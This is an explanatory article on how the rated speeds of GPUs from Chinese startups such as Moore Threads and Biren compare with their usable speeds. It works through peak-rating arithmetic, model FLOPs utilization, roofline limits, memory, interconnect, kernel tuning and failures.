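# Claimed and independently measured performance of GPUs from Chinese startups

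## What a GPU's rated speed means and how usable speed is measured

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games, but the same parallel arithmetic suits artificial intelligence, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia leads the market for both uses, but US export controls restrict what it can sell in China, and several Chinese startups now offer alternatives. Each startup publishes speeds for its chips, usually in TFLOPS (one TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second). These figures are upper limits. The speed a user gets depends on the task, the software and the rest of the machine, and outsiders have seldom been able to measure it.

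Six startups are relevant here. Moore Threads, which a former head of Nvidia's China business founded in 2020, makes gaming cards and data-centre chips. Lisuan, founded in 2021, sells consumer and professional graphics cards, according to a September 2026 report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, *东芯股份：“存算联融合芯片研发项目”将与存储主业形成协同*. Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame sell accelerators, which are chips for AI and other heavy computing rather than gaming. Enflame's chips are not strictly GPUs. A promotional 2026 article in 每日经济新闻, *6 月 15 日上会！燧原科技冲刺科创板 全栈技术助力商业化提速*, contrasts the company's design, tailored to AI from the start, with general-purpose GPUs.

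All the startups except Lisuan have listed their shares. Moore Threads joined Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, on 5 December 2025 (Global Times, *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026), and MetaX listed there the same month. Biren was Hong Kong's first listing of 2026, and Iluvatar CoreX also trades there. Enflame was the last to list, on 11 September 2026. *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies as Enflame Technology lists* (Chi, 2026) uses the popular name "four little dragons" for Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame, which leaves out Iluvatar, while Caixin Global (2026) counts five.

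### From cores and clock to a rated peak

A rated peak is the highest arithmetic rate a vendor states for a chip, and it usually comes from a multiplication, with no test involved:

rated peak = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

The middle term is usually 2 for a GPU's ordinary cores, because in each clock cycle a core can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, and the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Matrix multiplication repeats this step many times.

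For example, the MTT S80, a gaming card from Moore Threads, has 4,096 cores and a clock of 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion cycles per second. The formula therefore gives 4,096 × 2 × 1.8 billion, or about 14.7 trillion operations per second. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S80*, lists 14.4 TFLOPS.

The vendor's rating is only about 2% below the calculated speed, so the gap doesn't favor the vendor. The page for a sister card, Moore Threads' *MTT S3000*, lists the same core count, a clock of 1.9 GHz and a rating of 15.2 TFLOPS. Both cards' ratings work out to exactly 8 TFLOPS per GHz, which is what 4,000 cores would deliver. Somebody probably rounded the core count down from 4,096 before multiplying, or the real clocks may be nearer 1.76 and 1.86 GHz and the company rounded those up. The older S2000 doesn't follow this pattern. Tom's Hardware, a computer news site, lists it at 10.6 TFLOPS and roughly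 1.3 GHz, which fits the full 4,096 cores.

| Card | Cores | Stated clock | Cores × 2 × clock | Published FP32 rating | Published INT8 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT S2000 | 4,096 | about 1.3 GHz | 10.6 TFLOPS | 10.6 TFLOPS | 42.4 TOPS |
| MTT S80 | 4,096 | 1.8 GHz | 14.7 TFLOPS | 14.4 TFLOPS | – |
| MTT S3000 | 4,096 | 1.9 GHz | 15.6 TFLOPS | 15.2 TFLOPS | 57.6 TOPS |
| MTT S4000 | unknown | unknown | – | 25 TFLOPS | 200 TOPS |

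(FP32 and INT8 are number formats; TOPS counts trillions of whole-number operations per second.)

The 2% difference would matter little to a buyer, because it is too small to notice in any real workload. An outsider can calculate the S80's rating from its published core count and clock. Tom's Hardware had only question marks for those two figures on the S4000, a data-centre card, so its readers could not check the 25 TFLOPS rating in the same way. Lisuan provides even less information. A product page that Tom's Hardware described gives an FP32 rating ("up to 24 TFLOPS") for one of four professional cards and a dash for the other three.

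Speeds listed on third-party sites don't confirm a manufacturer's figure if they come from the same multiplication. TechPowerUp, an online hardware database, lists a Moore Threads card with 4,096 units at 1.3 GHz as reaching 10.65 TFLOPS under the heading "Theoretical Performance", a number that can be calculated without running the card. *Deep Dive Teardown of the Moore Threads MTT S80 M2008 Graphics Card*, the summary of a study by TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, also includes the S80's core count and clock. A teardown provides good evidence about a card's parts, such as the S80's Samsung memory chips, but none about how fast the card runs a program.

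The same caution applies to rankings based on rated speed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-Made PCIe 5.0 Gaming GPU Benchmarks Emerge (Updated)* places the S80's rating between those of Nvidia's RTX 3060 (12.7 TFLOPS) and RTX 3060 Ti (16.2 TFLOPS). That ranking is correct for ratings, but the S80 fell far behind cards with similar ratings in the early game tests the same article describes. A rated peak assumes that every unit is busy on every cycle, but in practice units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

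### One chip, several peaks

The S80's 14.4 TFLOPS applies to one number format, FP32, which stores each number in 32 bits. The choice of format is called precision. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of sizes less exactly. FP8 uses 8 bits. INT8 also uses 8 but holds only whole numbers, so vendors quote its speed in TOPS instead of TFLOPS. Shorter numbers are less accurate, but they need smaller multiplying circuits, so a designer can fit more of these circuits on a chip, and the same wires can carry more numbers in each cycle. Games mostly use FP32. Developers train most large language models in BF16, partly in FP8, and often convert a finished model's numbers to 8 bits or fewer to run it more cheaply.

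Chips for AI also contain a second kind of arithmetic unit, the matrix unit, which Nvidia and others call a tensor core. Matrix units only multiply small blocks of numbers, and each performs many multiply-and-add steps per cycle, while an ordinary core performs one. The chip in the S80 has 128 matrix units and 4,096 ordinary cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Moore Threads Unveils Chunxiao GPU*. The calculation that produced 14.7 TFLOPS does not include the matrix units.

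So one chip can have several valid peak speeds. Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU* reports four that Moore Threads gave for the S4000 at launch: 25 TFLOPS at FP32, 50 at TF32 (a shortened form of FP32 for matrix units), 100 at FP16 or BF16, and 200 TOPS at INT8. The largest is eight times the smallest. The spread is wider for the 1.3 GHz card, which TechPowerUp lists at 21.3 TFLOPS at FP16 and only 0.17 at FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations. For weather modelling, the FP16 rating would overstate that card's peak speed by a factor of 128.

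The ratios between formats also vary from card to card. INT8 runs at four times the FP32 rate on the S2000 and eight times on the S4000, so an analyst cannot work out a card's other rates from one published number. On the S3000 the ratio is 3.8. Its INT8 figure, 57.6, is exactly four times the S80's FP32 figure of 14.4, which suggests that the S3000's two ratings are based on different clock speeds. Sometimes the vendor gives no rates. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S4000*, marks each format only as "Supported".

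Sparsity can also double a chip's rated speed. Many of the weights in a trained neural network are close to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Some chips can therefore skip a fixed share of the multiplications, typically two in every group of four, if the model's developer has first set the corresponding weights to exactly zero. A sparse rating counts the skipped multiplications as though the chip had done them, so it is twice the dense rating, which assumes that none are skipped. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, has a dense peak of about 989 TFLOPS at BF16 and a sparse peak of about 1,979. Its dense peak at FP8 is also about 1,979, so a rating of 1,979 TFLOPS could be either sparse BF16 or dense FP8.

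Developers rarely train large models with this kind of sparsity, so the dense rating is the one to use for training. Comparing one chip's sparse INT8 rating with another's dense BF16 rating will typically make the first look four times as fast, even if the chips are identical and both ratings are accurate.

### Model FLOPs utilization

Once a chip is at work, the obvious thing to ask is what share of its rated peak it delivers. For training, the standard answer is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the arithmetic that a training run needs per second divided by the rated peak of the chips it uses:

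MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × rated peak per chip)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, each a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. Processing a token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters to reduce the model's error, adds about 4 more, 2 to trace the error back through each layer and 2 to work out the change to each parameter. Answering questions doesn't require a backward pass, so the factor falls to about 2.

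Suppose a cluster of 1,000 S4000 cards, the size Moore Threads announced with the card, trains a 7-billion-parameter model at an invented throughput of 1 million tokens per second. The run needs 6 × 7 billion × 1 million operations per second, or 42,000 TFLOPS. The cards' combined rated peak at BF16 is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 TFLOPS, so MFU is 42%.

The result depends heavily on which peak speed is the denominator. For the same run, dividing by the INT8 peak would give 21%, and dividing by the FP32 peak would give 168%, an impossible result and a sign that someone has mixed up the formats. The numerator can also vary. The factor of 6 leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text, and teams that include it report a higher MFU for the same run.

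Some teams also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. The repeated work doesn't train the model any faster, so MFU excludes it, but a related measure, hardware FLOPs utilization, includes it. If the team in the example recomputed everything, the factor would rise from 6 to 8 and the 42% would become 56%, even though the number of tokens processed would be the same.

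The formula needs a further adjustment for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, large parts of the network are split into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should count only the active parameters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the total would inflate MFU about eighteenfold. An error that large is easy to notice, but with a model that activates half its parameters, the same mistake would turn a true MFU of 25% into a believable 50%.

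Even a correct MFU does not show which chip is faster. A chip rated at 100 TFLOPS with an MFU of 42% delivers 42 TFLOPS, while one rated at 400 TFLOPS with an MFU of 30% delivers 120. A vendor that rates its chip modestly, or rounds the rating down, gets a higher MFU without the chip running any faster. Usable compute is MFU multiplied by rated peak, and tokens per chip per second on a model of known size is a more direct measure of it.

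### Who ran the test

The other thing to settle about any speed figure is where it came from. Evidence on these chips falls into five degrees of independence:

- A vendor's own figure. The company calculates or measures a speed and publishes it, having chosen the task and the settings itself.
- A vendor test with a partner. A customer, university or software firm takes part and puts its name to the result, but the vendor has a hand in the set-up and usually in the tuning.
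- A vendor submission under outside rules. The vendor still runs the test, on a task that others have fixed, and reviewers can object. MLPerf, a set of public AI speed tests from the industry body MLCommons, works this way.
- A user's report. Somebody who runs the chips for their own purposes, for example to train a model, publishes the speed they got.
- A purchase and test by a stranger. Someone with no tie to the vendor buys the product and decides what to run on it.

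A performance figure should be judged by who produced it, regardless of who published it. Most readers saw the S4000's four peak speeds in Wccftech and Tom's Hardware, but the figures are still the vendor's own. The same applies when a vendor describes tests run by its customers. The 每日经济新闻 article reports that Enflame's newest product has passed hardware, software and model tests at several leading internet companies, but it doesn't name the companies or give any speeds. The claim remains Enflame's own until one of those companies publishes something.

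Ownership also makes it harder to separate users' reports from vendors' claims. Tencent is Enflame's largest customer and so well placed to report on its chips as a user, but it also owns 20% of the company, according to Jon Peddie Research. The memory-chip maker Dosilicon holds about 35.87% of Lisuan, and Dosilicon's chairman told investors in September 2026 that Lisuan was still improving its cards' performance through new drivers. A shareholder may well be right, and often knows more than anyone else outside the firm, but its report is closer to the vendor's own figures than to an independent test.

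An independent test can still be inaccurate. The tester may be working with an early driver or unusual settings. The S80 tests in Tom's Hardware came from a graphics card collector known as Löschzwerg, who had used custom settings in one game, so the site could not compare that score with its own results. A vendor's engineers know their chip and can get speeds out of it that a newcomer cannot, so a well-documented vendor test may be the best available estimate of what the hardware can do with enough effort.

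Independent testing also depends on which chips outsiders can buy. Anyone could order the S80, a gaming card, from the online retailer JD.com for 2,999 yuan (about $440), but accelerators are mostly sold in bulk to data centres under contract. As a result, the most independent tests are concentrated on gaming cards, which contribute little to China's AI computing. For the chips that do contribute, analysts have to rely mainly on vendors, their partners and their customers.

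## Why a chip delivers less than its rated peak

The formula for a chip's rated peak includes only the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed. Seven causes account for most of the gap between that rating and the speed a user gets: memory bandwidth, memory capacity, interconnect (the links between chips), waiting between pipeline stages, slow or missing kernels, lowered clocks, and failures in long runs. All of them affect Nvidia's chips too. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, is the easiest to assess from outside because a specification sheet usually lists the figures needed for the calculation.

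### The roofline rule

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and the fetching is often the slower part. The roofline model, a standard rule in computer engineering, turns this into an upper limit:

attainable speed = the smaller of (rated peak) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte, or arithmetic intensity, is the amount of arithmetic a task performs on each byte the chip fetches. If a task does little arithmetic per byte, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory. More arithmetic per byte raises the limit in proportion, until it reaches the rated peak. That happens at the break-even point:

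break-even point = rated peak ÷ memory bandwidth

Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a dense 16-bit rating of 312 TFLOPS and a bandwidth of 2.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), so it breaks even at 156 operations per byte. The H100 breaks even at about 295. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, breaks even at only 37, because it can do far less arithmetic per second than the H100 and has slightly more bandwidth. *MTT S5000*, Moore Threads' product page for one of its accelerators, includes three unnamed chips in its comparisons, with ratings and bandwidths that exactly match those of the A100, H100 and H20.

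The Chinese chips' ratings themselves need some checking. Wccftech rates Moore Threads' S4000 at 100 TFLOPS at FP16, but TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI Training/Inference* (2023) gives up to 200. *MTT S4000 GEMM 优化全实现* (2026), on Moore Threads' blog, reports that the company's own library multiplies FP16 matrices at about 86 TFLOPS on this card. This supports the lower figure, because 86 would be a good result for a chip rated at 100 but a poor one for a chip rated at 200. At 100 TFLOPS and a bandwidth of 768 GB/s, the S4000 breaks even at about 130 operations per byte.

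The S5000's rated peak is less certain. IT之家's *摩尔线程宣布完成Kimi K3适配* (2026), a technology news report, gives a dense rating of up to 1,000 TFLOPS and a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, but no number format. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026) estimates that a fully loaded eight-card server will earn about 646,000 yuan a month, or 161,500 yuan per thousand TFLOPS. This implies 4,000 TFLOPS per server, or 500 per card. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the card is rated at 1,000 TFLOPS for FP8 and 500 for BF16, though neither document confirms this.

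Wccftech lists Biren's BR104 at 512 TFLOPS in BF16, with 819 GB/s of bandwidth. Biren rates the larger BR100 at 1,024 TFLOPS in its slides, and *Hot Chips 34* (2022), an independent analysis of the design by Chips and Cheese, gives its bandwidth as 1.6 TB/s.

| Chip | 16-bit dense rating (TFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even (operations per byte) | Limit at 100 operations per byte (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
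| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 | 148 |
| Moore Threads S4000 | 100 | 0.768 | 130 | 77 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 335 |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 500 (inferred) | 1.6 | 312 | 160 |
| Biren BR104 | 512 | 0.819 | 625 | 82 |
| Biren BR100 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 640 | 160 |

A chip's rating can be a poor guide to its limit in the last column. The BR104 has five times the S4000's rating, but at 100 operations per byte its limit is only 7% higher. The BR100 has a slightly higher rating than the H100 but less than half its limit. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out that the same task can be limited by memory bandwidth on one chip and by arithmetic on another. At 100 operations per byte, the H20 is the only chip in the table that could use all its arithmetic units.

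A large cache (fast memory on the chip itself) can ease the limit, which applies only to bytes that travel to and from main memory. Chips and Cheese expected the BR100 to run short of bandwidth more than the H100 if both found the same share of their data in cache, but noted that Biren's chip has much more cache, up to 256 MB. The extra cache helps with data the chip reuses quickly, but does little for the weights of a large language model, which take up many gigabytes and pass through the cache once for each token.

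### Prefill and decode

Language models run in two stages with very different intensities. In decode, the stage that produces the reply token by token, the chip has to read every active weight once per token. It performs 2 operations for each 2-byte BF16 weight, or about 1 operation per byte, which is far below every break-even point in the table.

The minimum time per token is then the number of bytes read divided by the memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses this as its baseline. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 16.1 GB of weights in BF16. The S4000 needs at least 21 milliseconds to read them, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second for a single user. That rate requires 0.8 TFLOPS, less than 1% of the chip's rated peak. The H100's limit is about 208 tokens per second, which uses a third of 1% of its rated peak. The H20's limit is about 248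 tokens per second, so it is faster than the H100 at this task, even though its rated peak is less than a sixth of the H100's.

A chip can get much closer to its rated peak during prefill, the stage that reads the prompt, than during decode. It can fetch each weight once and apply it to all the tokens in the prompt, so a 2,000-token prompt gives roughly 2,000 operations per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes prefill as able to approach peak speed. Moore Threads applies this difference in its white paper, which proposes the S5000 for prefill and an unnamed high-bandwidth GPU for decode.

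Operators can raise the intensity of decode by serving many users at once. The chip reads each weight once per step and uses it for every user, so 32 users give about 32 operations per byte. Counting only the weights, the S4000 would need about 130 simultaneous users before memory bandwidth stopped limiting it, the H100 about 295 and the BR104 about 625. Adding users doesn't raise the intensity of reading the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens, because each conversation has its own. *GQLA* (2026) puts standard attention, the step that reads this cache, at about 1 operation per byte.

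Some researchers therefore match chips by bandwidth instead of rated peak. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) describes tests of the MT-3000, a many-core processor rated at 32.4 TFLOPS with only 120 GB/s of bandwidth. About ten of these chips would match the rated peak of one Nvidia A800, but matching its bandwidth took 16. Throughput in the bandwidth-matched tests was at least double that in the peak-matched tests. The extra chips also added arithmetic capacity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bandwidth.

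The roofline also gives only an upper limit on performance. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares the H100 with the L40S, a cheaper Nvidia card with less than half the bandwidth, in a decode task with 32 sequences, BF16 weights and FP32 arithmetic. The roofline predicts that the H100 will be faster, but the L40S was faster except in the model's very large final layer, because the other layers divided into too few blocks of work to occupy all of the larger H100.

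### Memory capacity

Memory capacity, separately from memory speed, limits how many users a chip can serve at once during inference. A typical 8-billion-parameter model stores about 0.13 MB of KV cache per token, so a 4,000-token conversation takes about 0.5 GB. With the weights loaded, a 48 GB S4000 has room for about 60 such conversations, less than half the number it needs to make full use of its compute. The 32 GB BR104 has room for about 30 and needs 625. The 80 GB H100 also falls short, with room for about 120 of the 295 it needs.

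Training takes far more memory than inference. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the running averages used to compute later updates. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB, more than the combined memory of two S4000s. Processing text takes additional memory for activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the backward pass reuses.

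If the activations don't fit, the chip can recompute them, which raises the work from 6 operations per parameter and token to as many as 8. At 8, a run limited only by arithmetic takes a third longer, and its MFU can't exceed 75%. Alternatively, the developer can offload data to the server's main memory. The S4000's connection to the server carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, a twelfth of the card's memory bandwidth. Moving 16 GB across it takes a quarter of a second, and the arithmetic units are idle during that time unless the software schedules other work for them.

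Developers on Nvidia hardware also trade extra computation for memory, though a chip with less memory requires this sooner. The training runs in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), on A100s and H100s, all recompute activations to save memory. Better software can reduce the need to do this. *SonicMoE* (2025) reports 45% less activation memory than an earlier method for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

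### Interconnect and pipeline stages

Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange results as they work. In one common arrangement, each chip trains on different text, and the chips then combine their adjustments to the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16, the adjustments take up 14 GB, and the usual method sends about twice that amount out of each chip. Over a 400-gigabit network connection, the kind in Moore Threads' reference design for inference servers, the exchange would take about 0.56 seconds. Software can carry out most of the exchange while the chips compute if the arithmetic for that training step takes five seconds, but if it takes a tenth of a second, the chips will spend most of their time waiting.

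Links inside a server are faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs* compares the S4000's 240 GB/s with the 900 GB/s of NVLink, Nvidia's equivalent, in the H100's generation. The article adds that so much bandwidth would be overkill for a weaker chip, and dividing link speed by rated peak supports this. The S4000 has 2.4 GB/s for each rated TFLOPS, compared with 0.9 for the H100. The S5000, at 784 GB/s, has about 1.6 if its BF16 rating is 500 TFLOPS. The BR104, at 192 GB/s, has 0.4, so its links are likely to limit its performance much sooner than the S4000's.

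A chip's total link speed can overstate how fast it exchanges data with any one other chip. The BR100 has eight links of 64 GB/s each, so every chip in an eight-chip server can connect directly to every other. Chips and Cheese notes that this keeps delays short, but any two chips share only one 64 GB/s link.

A model that is too big for one chip can also run as a pipeline, with each chip holding some of the layers and passing its results to the next. The last chip has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and in the forward direction the first chip finishes early. In a simple schedule with stages of equal length, the idle share is:

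idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (batches + stages − 1)

If the developer splits each training step into 32 small batches, four stages leave the chips idle for 9% of the time and eight stages for 18%. Using more batches reduces this idle time, as does giving each chip several short groups of layers. Chips with half the memory need roughly twice as many stages, so small memory slows training in this way too.

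### Slow and missing kernels

A kernel is the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. It decides which thread (a stream of instructions) handles which numbers, and when to fetch them. The S4000 account on Moore Threads' blog shows how much depends on this. A developer started with a basic FP16 matrix multiplication that ran at 3.6 TFLOPS and rewrote it step by step:

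| Version | TFLOPS | Share of the 100 TFLOPS rating |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3.6 | 4% |
| Fetches the next block of data during arithmetic on the current one | 10.7 | 11% |
| Uses a block size that suits the S4000 | 26.3 | 26% |
| Simplifies address calculations and loads more data at once | 36.0 | 36% |
| Uses deeper blocks, so threads wait for one another less often | 42.6 | 43% |
| Loads still wider pieces and copies data in the background | 48.7 | 49% |
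| Final version | 53.6 | 54% |
| Moore Threads' own library | 86.0 | 86% |

The third row is an example of what goes wrong when code is moved from one maker's chips to another's. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and the S4000 runs them in groups of 128. With the block size that is standard on Nvidia chips, 96 of every 128 threads were idle. The developer found a suitable size by searching the header files of Moore Threads' software kit, and speed more than doubled.

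The final version is slightly slower in general use than the table shows. It rearranges one of the two matrices in advance and keeps the copy, which saved time because the test used the same matrices every time. This would also help in inference, where the weights stay fixed, but not in training, which changes them at every step. The nearly fifteenfold gain came entirely from software, and most of it doesn't depend on the saved copy, which added only about 2 TFLOPS.

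Vendors tune plain matrix multiplication first, but models also use many rarer operations, and each new model design tends to add more. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Moore Threads researchers, describes the manual work of porting and tuning new operations as a major challenge for platforms like theirs. *CANN Bench* (2026) describes the same problem for Huawei's Ascend chips, where new number formats and kinds of attention arrive faster than engineers can write kernels by hand.

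As a result, "supported" can mean several things. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a test suite that covers chips from Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX among others, warns that the same operation may run as native code, as a vendor's adaptation, through a compatibility layer, or not at all. Moore Threads announced support for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the day of its release in July 2026. IT之家 reports that the company's baseline for the model's new attention method was an implementation it had written for correctness. That is a sensible first step, but it does not show how fast the model runs.

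Measurements in *SpikingBrain* (2025) also show this unevenness. MetaX's C550 ran some layers faster than an A100 but ran linear attention, a less established operation, more slowly.

AI may now be shrinking the backlog. Cheng and colleagues trained a language model to write kernels for both Nvidia and Moore Threads GPUs, and report that it beat leading general-purpose models on a standard set of tasks and on a version adapted to Moore Threads' chips. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies a similar method to 45 common operations on MetaX chips, but it measures gains against code written by another language model rather than against MetaX's own library. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) compares generated kernels with Huawei's own library on Huawei chips. For the 16 operations in one group that passed the correctness checks, the best generated kernels were typically 1.54 times as fast as Huawei's,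 with a range from 0.38 to 71 times. The 71-fold gain probably reflects a very slow original, and the 0.38 result probably reflects an operation that Huawei had already tuned well.

*Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that on Meta's own accelerator, MTIA, kernels written in a higher-level language generally matched expert-tuned code across 17 less common operations. This suggests that a newcomer's software tools can produce efficient code. However, *KernelEvolve* (2025) notes that the public data used to train AI models contains almost nothing about MTIA, so Meta had to supply its AI kernel-writing system with the missing knowledge. Chinese startups face a similar problem because their chips also have much less public code than Nvidia's.

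### Clocks and failures

The rating formula may use a higher clock speed than the chip can sustain. Power use rises faster than clock speed because a higher clock usually needs a higher voltage. When a chip reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock. Large matrix multiplications are among the heaviest loads, so the clock tends to drop during the work that the rating describes. Decode slows less because it depends more on memory, which has a separate clock.

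Moore Threads lists the S4000 with 8,192 vector cores and a power limit of 450 watts, but doesn't give its clock speed. The FP32 rating of 25 TFLOPS implies about 1.53 GHz. If the card held only 1.3 GHz under load, its peak in every format would be 15% below the rating, and a buyer could not tell from the product page. Other makers' figures are uncertain for the same reason. In its report on Biren's 2022 presentation of the BR100, ServeTheHome cited 839 TFLOPS for an Intel chip at 1.6 GHz and cautioned that the finished product might run at a different speed.

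Failures matter mainly in training, where thousands of chips work in sync for weeks. When one breaks, the others usually have to stop, return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since then. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average and each failure sets the cluster back half an hour. A cluster of 1,000 chips then has a failure about every 44 hours and loses roughly 1% of its time. A cluster of 10,000 has one about every four and a half hours and loses about 10%. A slow chip can waste as much time as a broken one, because all the others wait for it at every step.

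Interruptions lower utilization on Nvidia chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for a training run on Nvidia's B300 while it ran steadily, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. For the S5000, Moore Threads advertises automatic detection of failed and slow machines and a 30% better "training success rate" in clusters of 10,000 chips. That figure is hard to use without the starting rate.

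### Losses that software can cure

Nobody can add bandwidth to a chip after the factory has made it, but new software can make the same chip much faster. Most of the seven causes have a part of each kind:

| Cause | What software can do | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | Serve more users at once, store weights in fewer bits | Bytes per second |
| Memory capacity | Store less, recompute or offload | Gigabytes per chip |
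| Interconnect | Exchange data during arithmetic | Speed of the links |
| Pipeline stages | Use more batches and better schedules | Number of stages a small memory requires |
| Kernels | Remove most of the loss | Number formats the chip can process |
| Clocks | Little | Power limit and energy per operation |
| Failures | Detect faults sooner, save progress more often | How often parts break |

A chip can also fall short of its peak because it lacks circuits for a number format that a model uses. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta trained its models on AMD's MI350X, which has no TF32 circuits and has to emulate each TF32 matrix multiplication with three in BF16. Largely for this reason, one model ran 18% slower than on Nvidia's B200. Meta expects to narrow the gap by improving the emulation and updating its models.

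A measurement stays valid longer if the chip is limited by memory bandwidth rather than software. A slow result from a chip's first year may only show that its kernels were immature. Better kernels cannot raise memory bandwidth, however, so the S4000 will always need at least 21 milliseconds to read 16.1 GB from memory. Storing the weights in 8 bits would halve that time, but it would also halve it on an H100, so the ratio between the two chips would stay the same.

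### Comparing shortfalls

Nvidia's chips also run well below their ratings. *SonicMoE* reports more than 550 TFLOPS on an H100 and 1,100 on a B300 for carefully tuned mixture-of-experts layers, about 56% and 49% of the dense peaks. The Beam run managed 21% for a whole model. It would be a mistake, then, to cut a Chinese chip's rating to the speed it achieves and compare the result with Nvidia's full rating. The correct comparison is:

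relative speed = ratio of rated peaks × ratio of utilizations

For example, a chip rated at 500 TFLOPS that runs at 30% of its peak delivers 150 TFLOPS. An H100 that runs at 40% of its peak delivers about 396. The first chip has 51% of the H100's rating but 38% of its useful speed, so a comparison with the H100 should discount the first chip's rating by 25%, not by the 70% it loses from its own peak.

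The difference can also favour the Chinese chip. The earlier figures for memory allow a rough comparison of how fast each chip could serve an 8-billion-parameter model, if it held as many 4,000-token conversations as would fit and reached its full memory bandwidth:

| Chip | Conversations that fit | Maximum tokens per second | Rated peak relative to H100 | Maximum speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
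| Nvidia H100 (80 GB) | 120 | 5,090 | 100% | 100% |
| Moore Threads S5000 (80 GB) | 120 | 2,430 | 51% (inferred) | 48% |
| Moore Threads S4000 (48 GB) | 60 | 970 | 10% | 19% |
| Biren BR104 (32 GB) | 30 | 770 | 52% | 15% |

For this task, the S4000's rating understates its maximum speed by almost half, while the BR104's implies more than three times the speed it could reach. Differences in kernel efficiency would also change these figures, probably in Nvidia's favour. But if the S4000 reached only 60% of its maximum and the H100 reached 80%, the S4000 would still deliver about 14% of the H100's speed, which is more than its rating implies.

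## What the vendors publish and what they compare themselves with

Any comparison with the H100 starts from a chip's rated peak performance, and even that is hard to determine for most of these companies. Biren put a full set of specifications on its conference slides in 2022. Moore Threads publishes only some figures, while MetaX and Enflame mostly describe their chips in words.

| Chip | 16-bit rating (TFLOPS) | 8-bit rating (TOPS or TFLOPS) | Memory | Bandwidth | Power limit | Origin of the 16-bit rating |
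|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 64 GB | 1.64 TB/s | 550 W | Company slides |
| Biren BR104 | 512 | 1,024 | 32 GB | 0.82 TB/s | 300 W | Press report at launch |
| Moore Threads S4000 | 100 or 200 | 200 | 48 GB | 0.77 TB/s | 450 W | Press reports at launch |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 500 (inferred) | 1,000 (inferred) | 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s | not found | Revenue estimate in a white paper |
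| MetaX C500 | 128 (doubtful) | 256 | 64 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 350 W | Unofficial database |
| MetaX C600 | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | – |
| Enflame S60 and L600 | words only | words only | words only | words only | words only | Listing document |
| Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai series | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | – |

The lower of the S4000's two FP16 ratings, 100 TFLOPS, is probably correct. The chip measured 86 TFLOPS in matrix multiplication, and EvoKernel Specs, an unofficial chip database, also lists 100. TechPowerUp lists 200 for both FP16 and INT8, but chips normally run 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit rate, as the BR100 and H100 do, so somebody probably copied the INT8 figure into the FP16 line.

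The C500's figures come from the same database, EvoKernel Specs, whose *沐曦 曦云 C500* entry labels them as vendor claims. The listed peak of 128 TFLOPS is hard to reconcile with *SpikingBrain*, which reports that MetaX's C550 ran some layers faster than an A100. A chip with the C500's listed figures would have 41% of the A100's peak and 90% of its bandwidth, so it should be slower at every operation. The C550 may be much faster than the C500, the A100 may have been running poor kernels, or the 128 TFLOPS figure may be too low.

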